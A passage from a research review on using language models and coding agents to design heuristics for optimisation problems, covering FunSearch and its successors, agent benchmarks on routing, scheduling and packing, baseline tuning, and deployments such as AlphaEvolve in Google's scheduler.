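Whether this is unfair depends on the question. If a firm needs a better routing program within days, $1,300 of computing is cheap compared with a specialist's wages, and it makes no difference whether the program came from insight or from 1,000 attempts. The number of attempts matters a great deal when the question is whether a model understands a problem as well as an expert does, and a fair report would then give the score at several budgets.

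Past problems and their solutions may also be in the training data, since anyone can read the submitted programs after a contest ends. Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance against contest date and found no notable change around the model's training cutoff. One of them, who helps organise the contests, also read all 12 AI programs that had reached a performance of 2,000 with feedback and found none similar enough to a human submission to suggest copying.

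These checks are reassuring about the models of early 2025, but they do not carry over to newer ones. Every contest in the benchmark took place before May 2025, so a model whose training data extends beyond that date has no later contests for comparison. Such models can be checked only on live contests or newly added problems, and the benchmark's designers say they will keep adding problems.

Contestants who write in Python can call OR-Tools, but an exact solver rarely gets far on a large problem within a two-second limit. Most strong entries therefore use simulated annealing or beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial solutions at each step. ALE-Agent suits this format. Two of the four hints its designers wrote for it are about simulated annealing, and Sakana AI says the agent struggled with problems that call for other types of algorithm. Imajuku and colleagues argue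 that the contests mirror industrial tasks such as delivery routing and crew scheduling. The tasks do look similar, but a planner who can let a program run overnight would often choose a different method.

Finally, 40 problems is a small sample. Imajuku and colleagues reply that a contest involves so much trial and error that luck at individual steps averages out, and that the organisers and contestants trust ratings from similar numbers of contests. This reply addresses luck within a contest but not differences between contests, which are large for AI systems. ALE-Agent came 154th in one contest and 21st in the next, and on the ten-problem version it scored above 2,400 on two problems and below 1,600 on three. Choosing different problems could easily move an average over ten such results by a hundred points or more.

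## Comparison with the strongest existing solvers

A contest ranks a new program against programs that people wrote in a few hours or weeks. But for the best-known routing, packing and scheduling problems, specialists have refined solvers for decades, and a firm can often download one for free. To be useful to such a firm, a language model has to beat one of these solvers or improve it. Many published comparisons, including the one that made the approach famous, used weaker solvers.

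### FunSearch and online bin packing

In December 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature*. A person first writes a working program and marks one function that the search may change. FunSearch then picks a few of the best versions of that function so far, shows them to a language model and asks for another. It runs the new version on a set of training instances, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. It keeps several separate populations of versions, called islands, and occasionally restarts the weaker ones so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. The language model does not change during the search. One experiment takes millions of calls to the model, and Sim, Renau and Hart quote an estimated price of $800 to $1,400 in *Beyond the Hype* (2025).

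FunSearch's result on a practical NP-hard problem was for online bin packing. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must choose a bin for each before seeing the next. The usual method, best fit, puts the item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch's function instead gives every bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what these functions do. One of them, which FunSearch developed using items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150, has eleven if-then steps but behaves simply. If some bin would have at most 7 units left after taking the item, the function chooses one with a very tight fit. Otherwise, it chooses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary.

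If an item of size 45 arrives and the fullest bin with room for it has 60 units free, best fit puts the item there. That leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's function leaves that bin open for a better match, such as an item of size 58. Waiting helps only if many more items are coming. With 500 items, the function used 2 per cent fewer bins than best fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items it used more bins.

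Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two adjustable thresholds. With thresholds of 5 and 24 instead of 7 and 21, it used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than FunSearch's function. The second function they examined, for bins of 100 and item sizes in a bell-shaped distribution around 40, is much harder to read because it subtracts the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score. They understood it only by recording which bins it chose. A variant of their rule with thresholds of 1 and 21 did about as well, using 0.12 per cent fewer bins. The tuning took a few minutes on a laptop. They concede that it helped to know in advance that something could beat best fit.

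To test how well such functions generalise, Sim and colleagues ran five functions written by language models and five standard heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. On instances with 5,000 items from the bell-shaped distribution, best fit used 4.14 per cent more bins than a simple lower bound, and FunSearch's function for that distribution used 0.69 per cent more. Over all 12 datasets, best fit came first, using 5.85 per cent more bins than the bound, and the same FunSearch function came last, using 113 per cent more. FunSearch's if-then function generalised better and came second overall.

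Best fit is a weak baseline on the distribution that FunSearch's functions are fitted to, because it uses no information about which items are likely to arrive. The two-threshold rule is a fairer baseline because it is fitted to the same distribution, and it removes FunSearch's advantage.

FunSearch has done better where people can check the result by proof. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses it to look for inputs on which best fit performs badly even when the items arrive in random order. Albers and colleagues had shown in 2021 that some inputs make best fit use at least 1.3 times the optimal number of bins on average. FunSearch and further human work raised this ratio to 1.5. A weak baseline cannot inflate this result, because the ratio depends only on how many bins best fit uses on the new input compared with the optimum.

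### What EoH and ReEvo changed

FunSearch evolves only code. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) introduces EoH, a method in which the model writes each idea in words as well as in code. EoH uses five kinds of prompt, some to explore new ideas and others to refine old ones. For bin packing, it used the same five training instances as FunSearch, with 5,000 items each, and reached comparable results with far fewer calls to the model. Sim and colleagues reran both functions on the distribution for which the functions were designed. With 1,000 items, EoH's function was 2.18 per cent above the lower bound and FunSearch's was 3.66 per cent above. With 10,000 items, EoH's was 0.56 per cent above and FunSearch's was 0.37 per cent above.

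ReEvo, also from 2024, uses two models. One compares earlier versions with their scores and writes hints about what seems to work, and the other writes the next version with these hints in its prompt.

Such elaborate searches may not be necessary. In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a very simple search as a baseline. It shows the model the best heuristic so far, asks for a new one, and keeps whichever scores better. With GPT-3.5, 500 rounds of this search gave better results on average than 5,000 independent attempts, so building on the best heuristic helps. Across nine models and four problems, the results of FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo varied widely with the problem and the model.

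In all these methods, a person writes most of the program and decides which function the model may rewrite. *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model had to write a complete solver for packing boxes in three dimensions under additional constraints. The first programs failed so often that the model needed ready-made code for checking the constraints and extra rounds for repairing bugs. Even then, it spent nearly all its effort on the function that scores possible placements, although it could have changed any part of the program. The finished program performed about as well as a human-designed greedy method. When its scoring function was placed inside a human-written search method, the result rivalled established solvers, but less so as the constraints became tighter. Earlier work may therefore have concentrated on scoring functions because of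 what the models of the time could do, and not only because researchers chose to.

### Coding agents on five problems

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, removed most of these restrictions. They gave general coding agents a workspace, a compiler and a set of development instances, and let them decide what to change. The agents were Codex with GPT-6-Astra (GPT below), Kimi-code with Kimi K3 (Kimi), Zcode with GLM-5.3 (GLM), and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek).

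Each problem had two tasks. In one, the agent had to improve a solver written by experts. In the other, it had to build a solver from scratch, given only the problem description, the development instances and a checker, though it could still use what it had learned in training about published algorithms. GPT attempted only the improvement task, and only for flow-shop scheduling and the travelling salesman problem.

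In most cases an agent could run 50 full evaluations, each testing one version of its program on every development instance. The agent then chose a final version, which Lv and colleagues ran on held-out instances.

| Problem | Development instances | Held-out instances | Time per held-out run | Expert solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling | 60, with 100 or 200 jobs | 180, with 300 to 800 jobs | 6 to 48 minutes | Iterated greedy search |
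| Travelling salesman | 33, with 5,087 to 19,402 cities | 21, with 21,215 to 47,608 cities | 1 hour | EAX |
| Glass cutting | 15 | 15 | 1 hour | Derived from the contest winner |
| Power-grid maintenance | 15 | 15 | 15 minutes | A published search program |
| Truck loading | 50 | 105 | 15 or 25 minutes | Based on the sixth-placed contest entry |

The last three problems come from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, a competition that the French and European operations research societies organise with a company. The glass manufacturer Saint-Gobain supplied the 2018 problem, the French grid operator RTE the 2020 problem and the car maker Renault the 2022 problem.

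### EAX, an expert solver for the travelling salesman problem

The name EAX stands for edge assembly crossover, the method that Yuichi Nagata and Shigenobu Kobayashi use to combine two tours. Their program works as follows:

1. It builds a population of tours, 300 by default. Each starts as a random tour, which the program improves by replacing pairs of links until no such replacement shortens it.
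2. It pairs the tours at random. For tours A and B, it ignores the links that both contain and looks at the links that only one of them has.
3. It divides these remaining links into closed loops in which links from A and links from B alternate.
4. It picks one or more of the loops, removes their A links from tour A and inserts their B links. Every city loses as many links as it gains, so it still has two.
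5. The result may consist of several separate rings. If so, the program opens two rings at a time and joins them in the cheapest way it can find, until one tour remains.
6. It makes 30 new tours like this for each pair and replaces A with one that is shorter but doesn't make the population too uniform.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until the tours stop improving.

For example, suppose tour A visits eight cities in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and tour B visits them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 7, 6, 8. The tours differ around cities 2 and 3 and around cities 6 and 7, which gives two loops. The first loop contains links 1–2 and 3–4 from A and links 1–3 and 2–4 from B. Replacing A's links in this loop with B's produces the tour 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. If B's order is shorter in the first half and A's is shorter in the second, the new tour is shorter than either. With tens of thousands of cities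 there can be very many such loops, and the program can test each local difference almost separately.

A larger population has more good links to combine and tends to produce shorter tours in the end, but each generation takes longer. The default setting of 300 seems to have been too large for an hour's run on these instances. With that setting, the solver came within about 0.3 per cent of the best-known tours on the five smallest held-out instances, but its tours on the two largest were still more than 7 per cent too long. Its mean gap over all 21 was 2.24 per cent.

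All four agents reduced that gap enormously:

| Solver | Development gap | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|
| EAX, default population of 300 | 0.371% | 2.241% |
| EAX, population of 100 | 0.0217% | 0.0143% |
| EAX improved by Kimi | 0.0060% | 0.0144% |
| EAX improved by DeepSeek | 0.0048% | 0.0203% |
| EAX improved by GLM | 0.0084% | 0.0511% |
| EAX improved by GPT | 0.0035% | 0.0734% |
| Built from scratch by DeepSeek | 0.39% | 0.40% |
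| Built from scratch by Kimi | 0.58% | 0.73% |
| Built from scratch by GLM | 1.63% | 2.20% |

For a 10,000 km tour, the default version of EAX would produce a route 224 km too long, and Kimi's version one 1.4 km too long. But changing only the population size in the original program, from 300 to 100, also reduces the excess to 1.4 km. Lv and colleagues found that the agents had kept the crossover method but changed the population size, the starting tours and the timing of the search phases, among other things, and added some local search.

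The agents' additional changes helped on the development instances, where all four improved versions beat the population of 100 by a factor of 2.6 to 6. That advantage disappeared on the larger held-out instances. GPT's improved version was the best of the four in development and the worst in the final test. Its two largest instances account for 79 per cent of its total gap, but without them its mean gap would still be about 0.017 per cent, twice that of the population of 100.

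The solvers that DeepSeek and Kimi built from scratch are much better than the textbook heuristics described earlier, which give tours 2 to 25 per cent too long. GLM's is only about as good as the best of those heuristics. All three are far worse than the expert solver, EAX, with a population of 100. DeepSeek's gap of 0.40 per cent is 28 times that of EAX at this setting, and none of the 630 held-out runs reached a best-known tour. But all three solvers, including GLM's with its gap of 2.20 per cent, look successful when compared with the default version of EAX.

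### Flow-shop scheduling, where starting from scratch worked best

In permutation flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and every machine handles the jobs in the same sequence. The goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Suppose job A needs one hour on the first machine and four on the second, and job B needs three hours and then one. If A goes first, both jobs finish after six hours. If B goes first, they take eight, because A's four-hour step can't start until hour four.

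The expert solver for this problem removes a few jobs from the sequence, puts each back in the best position, improves the result with small changes, and sometimes accepts a worse sequence to avoid getting stuck. Lv and colleagues compared each schedule with the benchmark's upper bound, the finishing time of a schedule already found. On the held-out instances, the expert solver was 2.05 per cent above this bound, and the agents' improved versions were between 0.45 and 1.08 per cent above it.

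The solvers that Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek built from scratch averaged 0.22, 0.45 and 0.46 per cent below the bound. They beat the bound in 1,333, 1,527 and 1,303 of 1,800 runs each, while the original solver never did. They also beat every improved version of the original solver. Starting from the original solver may have limited the agents to a weak design, though the experiment doesn't test this.

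This is the study's clearest case of agents designing good algorithms, but the solvers used for comparison were modest. The expert solver belongs to a family from 2007, and the second human reference, a basic version of another search method, did worse still, at 2.35 per cent. The benchmark dates from 2015, so its bounds may not match the best schedules known today. Lv and colleagues limit their claim to the solvers they tested.

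On the flow-shop task, ReEvo, an example of the older approach, used the same DeepSeek model but could rewrite only the function that decides which jobs to remove. Its solver had a held-out gap of 1.94 per cent, hardly better than the original. DeepSeek's coding agent, which could change the whole program, reached 1.08 per cent. OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves whole programs as AlphaEvolve does, reached 0.91 per cent. On EAX the agent did better, with 0.020 per cent against OpenEvolve's 0.041. Being able to change the whole program seems to have mattered more than whether an agent or a fixed loop made the changes.

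### Industrial problems

In the glass-cutting problem, a program plans how to cut a list of rectangular pieces from large sheets. The cuts must avoid defects in the glass, run straight from edge to edge in a limited number of stages, and respect the order in which the pieces are needed. The score is the share of the glass used that doesn't end up in a piece. On the held-out instances, the solver derived from the 2018 winner wastes 5.3 per cent, and GLM's solver, the best that an agent built from scratch, wastes 18.7 per cent. To produce 100 square metres of pieces, the 2018-derived solver uses about 106 square metres of glass and GLM's uses about 123.

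It is unclear whether more computing would have closed this gap. GLM's solver used about twice as much processor time as the winner's. Kimi's solver, whose plans wasted 27.4 per cent of the material, stopped after an average of 80 seconds of processor time, although each run could have used eight processors for an hour. All of the agents' cutting plans followed the rules, so the difficulty was in finding good ones.

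Truck loading gave a similar result. A program must decide which car parts travel on which truck and how to stack them, without overloading an axle or blocking parts that have to come off first. It minimises the cost of transport plus storage for parts that arrive early. Lv and colleagues compared each solver's costs with the lowest in the contest, using the 83 held-out instances that every solver handled in all its runs. The expert solver's costs were 0.4 per cent above the lowest, while those of the solvers that agents wrote from scratch were 21.7 per cent (Kimi), 34.1 per cent (DeepSeek) and 63.4 per cent (GLM) above it.

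However, the solvers built from scratch returned a valid plan in all 315 runs, while the expert solver did so in only 271. Averages over the 83 shared instances leave out every case where the expert solver failed, and in those cases a firm could use the agent's plan instead.

In the maintenance problem, a program schedules work on power lines to keep the risk to the grid low without exceeding the available resources. The agents did well when writing solvers for this problem from scratch. The expert solver returned a valid schedule in 24 of 45 held-out runs, while GLM's and DeepSeek's solvers did so in all 45 and Kimi's in 44. On the six instances that every solver handled reliably, Kimi's and DeepSeek's schedules had 2.7 and 2.5 per cent less risk than the expert solver's, while GLM's had 4.2 per cent more.

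Improving an existing solver was the safer task. It led to gains on all three problems, although some were small:

| Problem | Expert solver | Improved by Kimi | Improved by GLM | Improved by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass cutting: waste | 5.34% | 5.19% | 5.32% | 5.30% |
| Maintenance: risk score, six instances | 17,166 | 16,981 | 16,959 | 16,987 |
| Maintenance: valid runs of 45 | 24 | 27 | 38 | 34 |
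| Truck loading: gap to lowest contest cost, 83 instances | 0.42% | −0.29% | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| Truck loading: valid runs of 315 | 271 | 299 | 275 | 271 |

Kimi's version of the truck-loading solver started from the sixth-placed contest entry. On average, its costs were lower than the best that any team had achieved on each instance in the contest. It also returned 28 more valid plans than that entry.

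### Rankings that changed and runs that failed

An agent chooses its final version based on its results on the development instances, but the best agent in development was often not the best in the final test. GPT fell from first to last on the travelling salesman problem. GLM's improved glass-cutting program had the lowest waste of the three in development and the highest in the test. When the agents wrote flow-shop scheduling programs from scratch, Kimi went from first to third.

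The solvers also failed more often on new instances. On the maintenance problem, the three improved solvers returned valid schedules in 44 or 45 of 45 development runs, but in only 27 to 38 of 45 held-out runs. Some of Kimi's runs crashed, and in other cases the official checker rejected the schedule.

A solver can also return a valid solution after exceeding its memory or time limit. GLM's improved glass-cutting solver used more memory than the rules allowed in 15 of its 45 held-out runs, so its small gain over the contest winner wasn't achieved under equal conditions. The flow-shop solver that Kimi wrote from scratch exceeded its time limit by more than a second in 279 of 1,800 runs, though never by more than six seconds. This hardly affects the comparison, since the runs lasted at least six minutes, but it would matter in a system that stops the program at the limit, before it has returned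 an answer.

### How much depends on the baseline

The travelling salesman result shows why anyone testing a new solver should first tune the old one to the same instances and time limit. In this case, that would have taken one extra test. On the development instances, EAX with a population of 100 had a gap of 0.022 per cent, against 0.371 per cent for the default. One full evaluation took about 95 hours of processor time, so 50 would take about 4,750 hours. It is unfair to compare an agent given that much processor time with a solver that nobody has tuned.

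The agents did achieve something useful with EAX, because tuning is a large part of the work of getting an algorithm into use. A firm that used the default settings and had no staff who understood them would have gained almost all of the available improvement by handing the program to an agent. But the population test undermines the claim that the agents found a better way of solving the problem.

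A population of 100 is not the right setting for every instance either. On one with 21,553 cities, the default of 300 had a gap of 0.0015 per cent, against 0.0054 per cent for the smaller population. Over all the held-out runs, the default reached the best-known tour seven times and the population of 100 only once. A version that chose its population according to the number of cities would probably have beaten both, and perhaps all the agents' versions too.

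Nobody ran a similar test for the other problems, and some of the reference solvers were not the strongest available. The maintenance reference solver's risk was 3.2 per cent above the best published contest results on the six shared instances. Based on the published scores, the risk of the solver Kimi wrote from scratch was about 1 per cent above those results. It therefore beat the reference without matching the best teams, although some of the best results came from 90-minute runs and Kimi's program had 15 minutes.

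The solvers also used very different amounts of processor time within the same time limit. On the maintenance problem, the expert solver used only one of the four available processors, while the solver Kimi wrote from scratch used all four. Extra processor time can't be the whole explanation for the models' better results, because DeepSeek's solver used about as much as the expert's and still found better schedules on average. In truck loading, Kimi's improved version used about six times as much recorded processor time as the original. Using idle processors is a real improvement for a firm that owns them, but anyone comparing the algorithms would also want to see the original run on all eight processors.

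The differences between agents are less certain than they appear in the tables. Lv and colleagues ran each finished solver three or ten times on every held-out instance, which measures how much the results vary with the solver's random choices. But each agent developed its solver for a given task only once. If GLM had started again on truck loading, it might have found a better design and beaten Kimi. Zhang and colleagues repeated each of their searches five times for this reason, on much smaller problems where repetition was practical. Only three models, not including GPT, built solvers from scratch, and GPT ran the improvement tasks at a medium reasoning setting.

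Kimi's gain in glass cutting depends less on a weak reference than the other gains on the industrial problems. Kimi started from a solver derived from the contest winner, and its new solver kept to the memory limit, did better on 13 of the 15 held-out instances and did equally well on the other two. The gain was small, however. Waste fell from 5.34 to 5.19 per cent, which saves less than 0.2 square metres of glass for every 100 square metres of pieces.

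## From a test score to an algorithm in use

Before switching to Kimi's glass-cutting solver, a glassworks would want to know whether the small gain is real and how the solver performs on the factory's own orders. It would also want to know which of Kimi's changes produced the gain, because otherwise nobody can guess whether the gain will hold for a new range of window sizes.

### Races between programs

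The complaint that such tests explain too little is older than language models. In *Testing Heuristics*, the operations researcher Hooker (1995) compared most experiments on heuristics to track meets. Someone races a new algorithm against known ones on a standard set of instances and publishes if it wins. Hooker objected that the race shows which program is faster but not why. Each program contains every trick its programmers could think of, so the programs differ in many ways at once, and nobody can tell which differences mattered.

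Comparisons between programs are rarely fair either. Developers tune a new program to the benchmark, but no rule settles how much they should tune the competing one. The EAX solver in the previous section, for example, was not tuned. Hooker also saw a bias in the benchmarks themselves. Instances usually enter the literature in a paper whose own algorithm solves them well, so later algorithms with different strengths look poor on them and are less likely to be published.

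Hooker's alternative was the controlled experiment, and his example comes from satisfiability. Many solvers pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, and simplify the formula each time, repeating these steps to build a tree of cases. The rule for picking the next variable seems to be a key to their speed. Hooker and V. Vinay asked why some rules work better than others. Good rules might steer towards cases that are likely to be satisfiable, or they might simplify the formula as much as possible. Because these explanations lead to different predictions about which rules should win, Hooker and Vinay tested the rules in plain solvers without other accelerating devices. The results contradicted the first explanation and agreed with the second.

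That study gives anyone designing the next rule a place to start, although by the usual standard it contributed nothing, since its best times were slower than some published ones. Hooker also advised counting the cases in the tree instead of measuring running time, because the count does not depend on the machine or the programmer's skill.

He thought races were suitable for development, where someone has to judge a finished product, but not for research. A haulage firm is doing development, so it could reasonably answer that it needs a better program and can do without the explanation. This answer holds as long as the firm's instances resemble those in the race.

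Hooker complained that races between algorithms waste researchers' time on polishing code. Coding agents have weakened that complaint, since they now do the polishing. But they have probably worsened another problem Hooker described, that most of what people understand about an algorithm comes from informal tinkering while they design it. When an agent tries 50 versions overnight, nobody learns from the tinkering unless someone reads the logs.

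### Removing one component at a time

The simplest controlled experiment on a solver written by a model is to remove one component at a time and rerun the program on held-out instances. Suppose an agent has added a better starting route, a new kind of move and a restart rule to a routing solver, and the gap has fallen from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The tester builds three more versions, each with one addition switched off. If the gap is 2.8 per cent without the new move but stays at about 1 per cent when either of the other additions is switched off, the new move accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The firm may be able to drop the other two, leaving less code to maintain.

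The test can mislead if two components do the same job. The better start and the restart rule might both make up for poor early choices, in which case removing either one would leave the gap unchanged but removing both would raise it. To catch this, the tester can run all eight combinations of the three additions, a version of the factorial design that Hooker recommended. An agent also tunes its program with every part in place, so a version with a part missing may do badly only because its settings no longer suit it. Each version therefore needs its own tuning on the development instances.

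Evaluating eight versions takes less computation than the search that produced the solver. It needs eight full evaluations before any extra tuning, while the agents that worked on EAX could run 50.

### Averages and the user's own instances

Different solvers do best on different instances. Suppose solver A has a gap of 1 per cent on city rounds and 5 per cent on rural ones, while solver B has a gap of 3 per cent on both. On a benchmark where 80 per cent of the rounds are in cities, A is better, with an average gap of 1.8 per cent. For a firm with 80 per cent rural rounds, A's average gap is 4.2 per cent, so B is better. Using A in the city and B in the country would be best for the firm, with an average gap of 2.6 per cent.

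Choosing a solver for each instance is called algorithm selection, a problem that John Rice set out in 1976. The most it can gain is the difference in performance between the best single solver and an oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks the best solver for the instance. A real selector has to predict the best solver from features such as the number of customers and how tightly they cluster. A firm with spare processors can instead run several solvers in parallel and keep the best result.

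The choice of baseline can matter a great deal, even among very simple methods. *DynaSchedBench* (2026), a scheduling benchmark, combines eight rules for ordering jobs with three for assigning them to machines. The average excess in the time needed to finish all jobs was 1.11 per cent for the best of the 24 combinations, 1.94 per cent for the median and 51.52 per cent for the worst. Ten language models acting as schedulers scored between 1.01 and 1.93 per cent, and the best of them was statistically indistinguishable from the best combination. A tester who had compared the models only with a weak combination would have reported a large advantage for them. An oracle that picked the best of the 24 combinations for each problem would do at least as well as the best single combination, and probably better.

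A user can also search for instances on which a solver does badly. Fravel and colleagues propose that every experimental paper report the hardest instances for its own solver found within a fixed search budget. For a flow-shop problem with ten jobs and five machines, their search found an instance that took the solver CP Optimizer 238.6 seconds, while the hardest of 100,000 random instances took 4.5 seconds.

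A good average can hide losses that a firm would notice. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) studied requests arriving at a graphics processor in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Each request has a value and takes up part of a batch with limited capacity, and the program must accept or reject it without knowing how many more will come. This is an online version of the knapsack problem. The existing method accepts requests in order of arrival. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write replacements using two days of real traffic, then tested them on five later days. They varied only what the search for replacements rewarded, and ran each search five times.

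| What the search rewarded | Average gain over the existing method | Streams on which the new program was worse | Change on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the existing method | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| The same, with difficult streams added in training | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | +6.0% |
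| None (an existing rule by human designers) | 6.2% | 0% | +2.4% |

The programs in the first row lost mainly on short streams. They rejected low-value requests in the hope of better ones, and when the stream ended early the batch stayed partly empty. This is the kind of explanation Hooker wanted, because it predicts that the programs will do badly on a quiet night. Adding difficult streams to the training did not help, since the search still scored candidates by their average, so gains on long streams could offset losses on short ones.

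Rewarding the average of the worst 5 per cent of differences nearly removed the losses but gave up more than half the average gain. A firm that cares only about the monthly total would be right to prefer the first row, while one that has promised each customer a certain level of service would prefer the fourth.

The same measure also limits how much further the new program can be from the unknown optimum than the old one. For each stream, the new program's distance from the optimum equals the old program's distance plus the difference between the two programs. The average of the worst 5 per cent of the new distances therefore can't exceed the worst-5-per-cent average of the old distances plus the same average for the differences. If the old program's worst distances average 20 units and the worst differences average −3, the new program's worst distances average at most 17, even though nobody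 has computed an optimum. Karimi and colleagues applied a statistical test of this condition to fresh instances of seven problems, and 24 of 35 searches passed at 99 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers instances drawn from the same source as the test data, so it no longer holds if the traffic changes.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

The best-documented case of a model-written heuristic in use comes from Google. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines, and every job needs some processor capacity and some memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call this idle capacity stranded. Assigning the jobs is a form of online bin packing in which each item has two sizes.

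AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Borg was already using and evolved a replacement. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The new function is

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine X has 4 cores and 64 GB free, so $c = 0.5$, $m = 0.125$ and the score is −4.875. Machine Y has 8 cores and 32 GB free, so both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. The job goes to Y, which keeps 6 cores and 24 GB in the same proportion as before, whereas X would have been left with 2 cores and 56 GB of memory that few jobs could use. The last two terms produce this preference for balance, because their sum is smallest when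 $c$ and $m$ are equal.

The first two terms are more surprising because they favour machines with more free capacity. Machine Z, with exactly 2 cores and 8 GB free, scores −4, lower than Y, although the job would fill Z perfectly and best fit would choose it. Testing the function with some of its four terms removed would show whether this preference helps at Google or is incidental. Google's account of the function reports no such test.

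The engineers scored candidates in a simulator built from historical snapshots of the fleet's jobs and machines. They then compared the best candidate with the old function on recent data that had not been used in the search, and rolled it out to the whole fleet when it did better. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new function freed an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year.

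Deploying the function was comparatively safe because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot produce an invalid assignment. The short code also reduced the risk because it is easy to read and debug, which was one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same purpose.

Outsiders can read the formula and try it on their own jobs, but they can't check the 0.7 per cent figure, because Google hasn't published the old function's results, the simulator or a margin of error. The rollout also makes it harder to know what the gain is measured against, since no part of the fleet still runs the old function, unless Google kept some clusters back without mentioning it. In the claim's favour, Google pays for its own machines and would lose money by keeping a worse scheduler.

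Production use remains rare. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares scheduling and resource-management systems and finds a reported production deployment only for AlphaEvolve. The survey also warns that evolved programs can overfit the simulator that scores them.

### Other deployments in 2026

Outside Google, the clearest example on an NP-hard problem is a warehouse in Poland where the logistics company FM Logistic stores goods in more than 17,700 picking locations. Operators on electric trucks collect the goods. FM Logistic (2026) describes the task as grouping orders into missions of 16 so that the operators travel as little as possible. The distance of each mission depends on the best route through its locations, and finding that route is a travelling salesman problem.

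AlphaEvolve again started from the company's existing program, which built routes one greedy step at a time. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) report in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* that the new program improved routing efficiency by 10.4 per cent and is running in production. It saves over 15,000 km a year at full scale, which implies that the operators used to travel roughly 145,000 km a year.

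The new program differs from the old one in three ways. It starts each mission from a dense cluster of items, filters candidate orders quickly before simulating distances for the best of them, and returns orders to the pool when they don't fit well. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria do not report what each change contributes. With 60 tours to evaluate, testing all eight combinations of these changes would have taken little compute, and the results would help in deciding which changes to carry over to another warehouse.

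The search scored its candidates on those 60 tours, about an hour's work. It is unclear from the account whether the 10.4 per cent comes from the same tours, from later ones or from use in the warehouse. If it comes from the same ones, part of it may be overfitting. The search also started from a greedy program, and nobody has published a comparison with a strong routing solver given the same time limit. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, so both employers benefit from the story. Still, FM Logistic has kept the program running and plans to extend it to other sites.

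*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists other customers, several of which used the system for forecasting, machine learning or making software run faster. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, comes closer to the subject of this report. It reports running times more than 90 per cent shorter in early testing, but the tests used benchmark data and customers were not yet using the result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of Google's own infrastructure, with uses such as deciding which data to keep in a fast memory. Nearly all of these figures come from Google.

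*Simple is Better* (2026) describes a better way to measure a gain in live use. On one day in May 2026, engineers at Alibaba split the traffic of one production cluster to test a new rule for distributing requests among the machines that run a language model. The rule is not presented as AI-written. One third of the traffic went to a cluster with the new rule and two thirds to a cluster with the old one, and the engineers sized the clusters so that each processor received the same number of requests. The average wait for the first piece of an answer was 39 per cent shorter with the new rule. Both rules faced the same day's traffic, so a quiet day could not explain the difference. However, the test lasted only one day, and a firm planning deliveries would want its test to cover at least one busy season.

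### How reliable the measurements are

Small gains in running time are hard to measure even in a laboratory. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audits three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, which test software speed rather than NP-hard problems. Each benchmark gives a coding agent a real software project, has it make some operation faster without breaking anything, and compares its change with a reference patch written by human developers.

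Chen and colleagues reran all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each.

| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster than the original in all 12 runs | Valid by the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

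The low figure for GSO understates how often patches made programs faster. Its rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times faster, and most of the patches that failed the rule were still faster than the original program on every machine. In SWE-Perf, the typical reference patch changes the running time by 0.03 per cent, while repeated runs of the same patch vary by about 1.4 percentage points, so an agent that "matches the reference" may not have made the program any faster.

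The formula that combines the tasks can matter as much as the timing. SWE-fficiency divides each patch's speed-up by the reference's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios over 498 tasks, with 0.001 as the lowest possible ratio. An agent that matches the reference on 497 tasks and scores 0.001 on the last one gets $498/(497 + 1000)$, or about 0.33. Among the eight entries that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight. When they limited the penalty for any single task, six of the eight entries changed rank.

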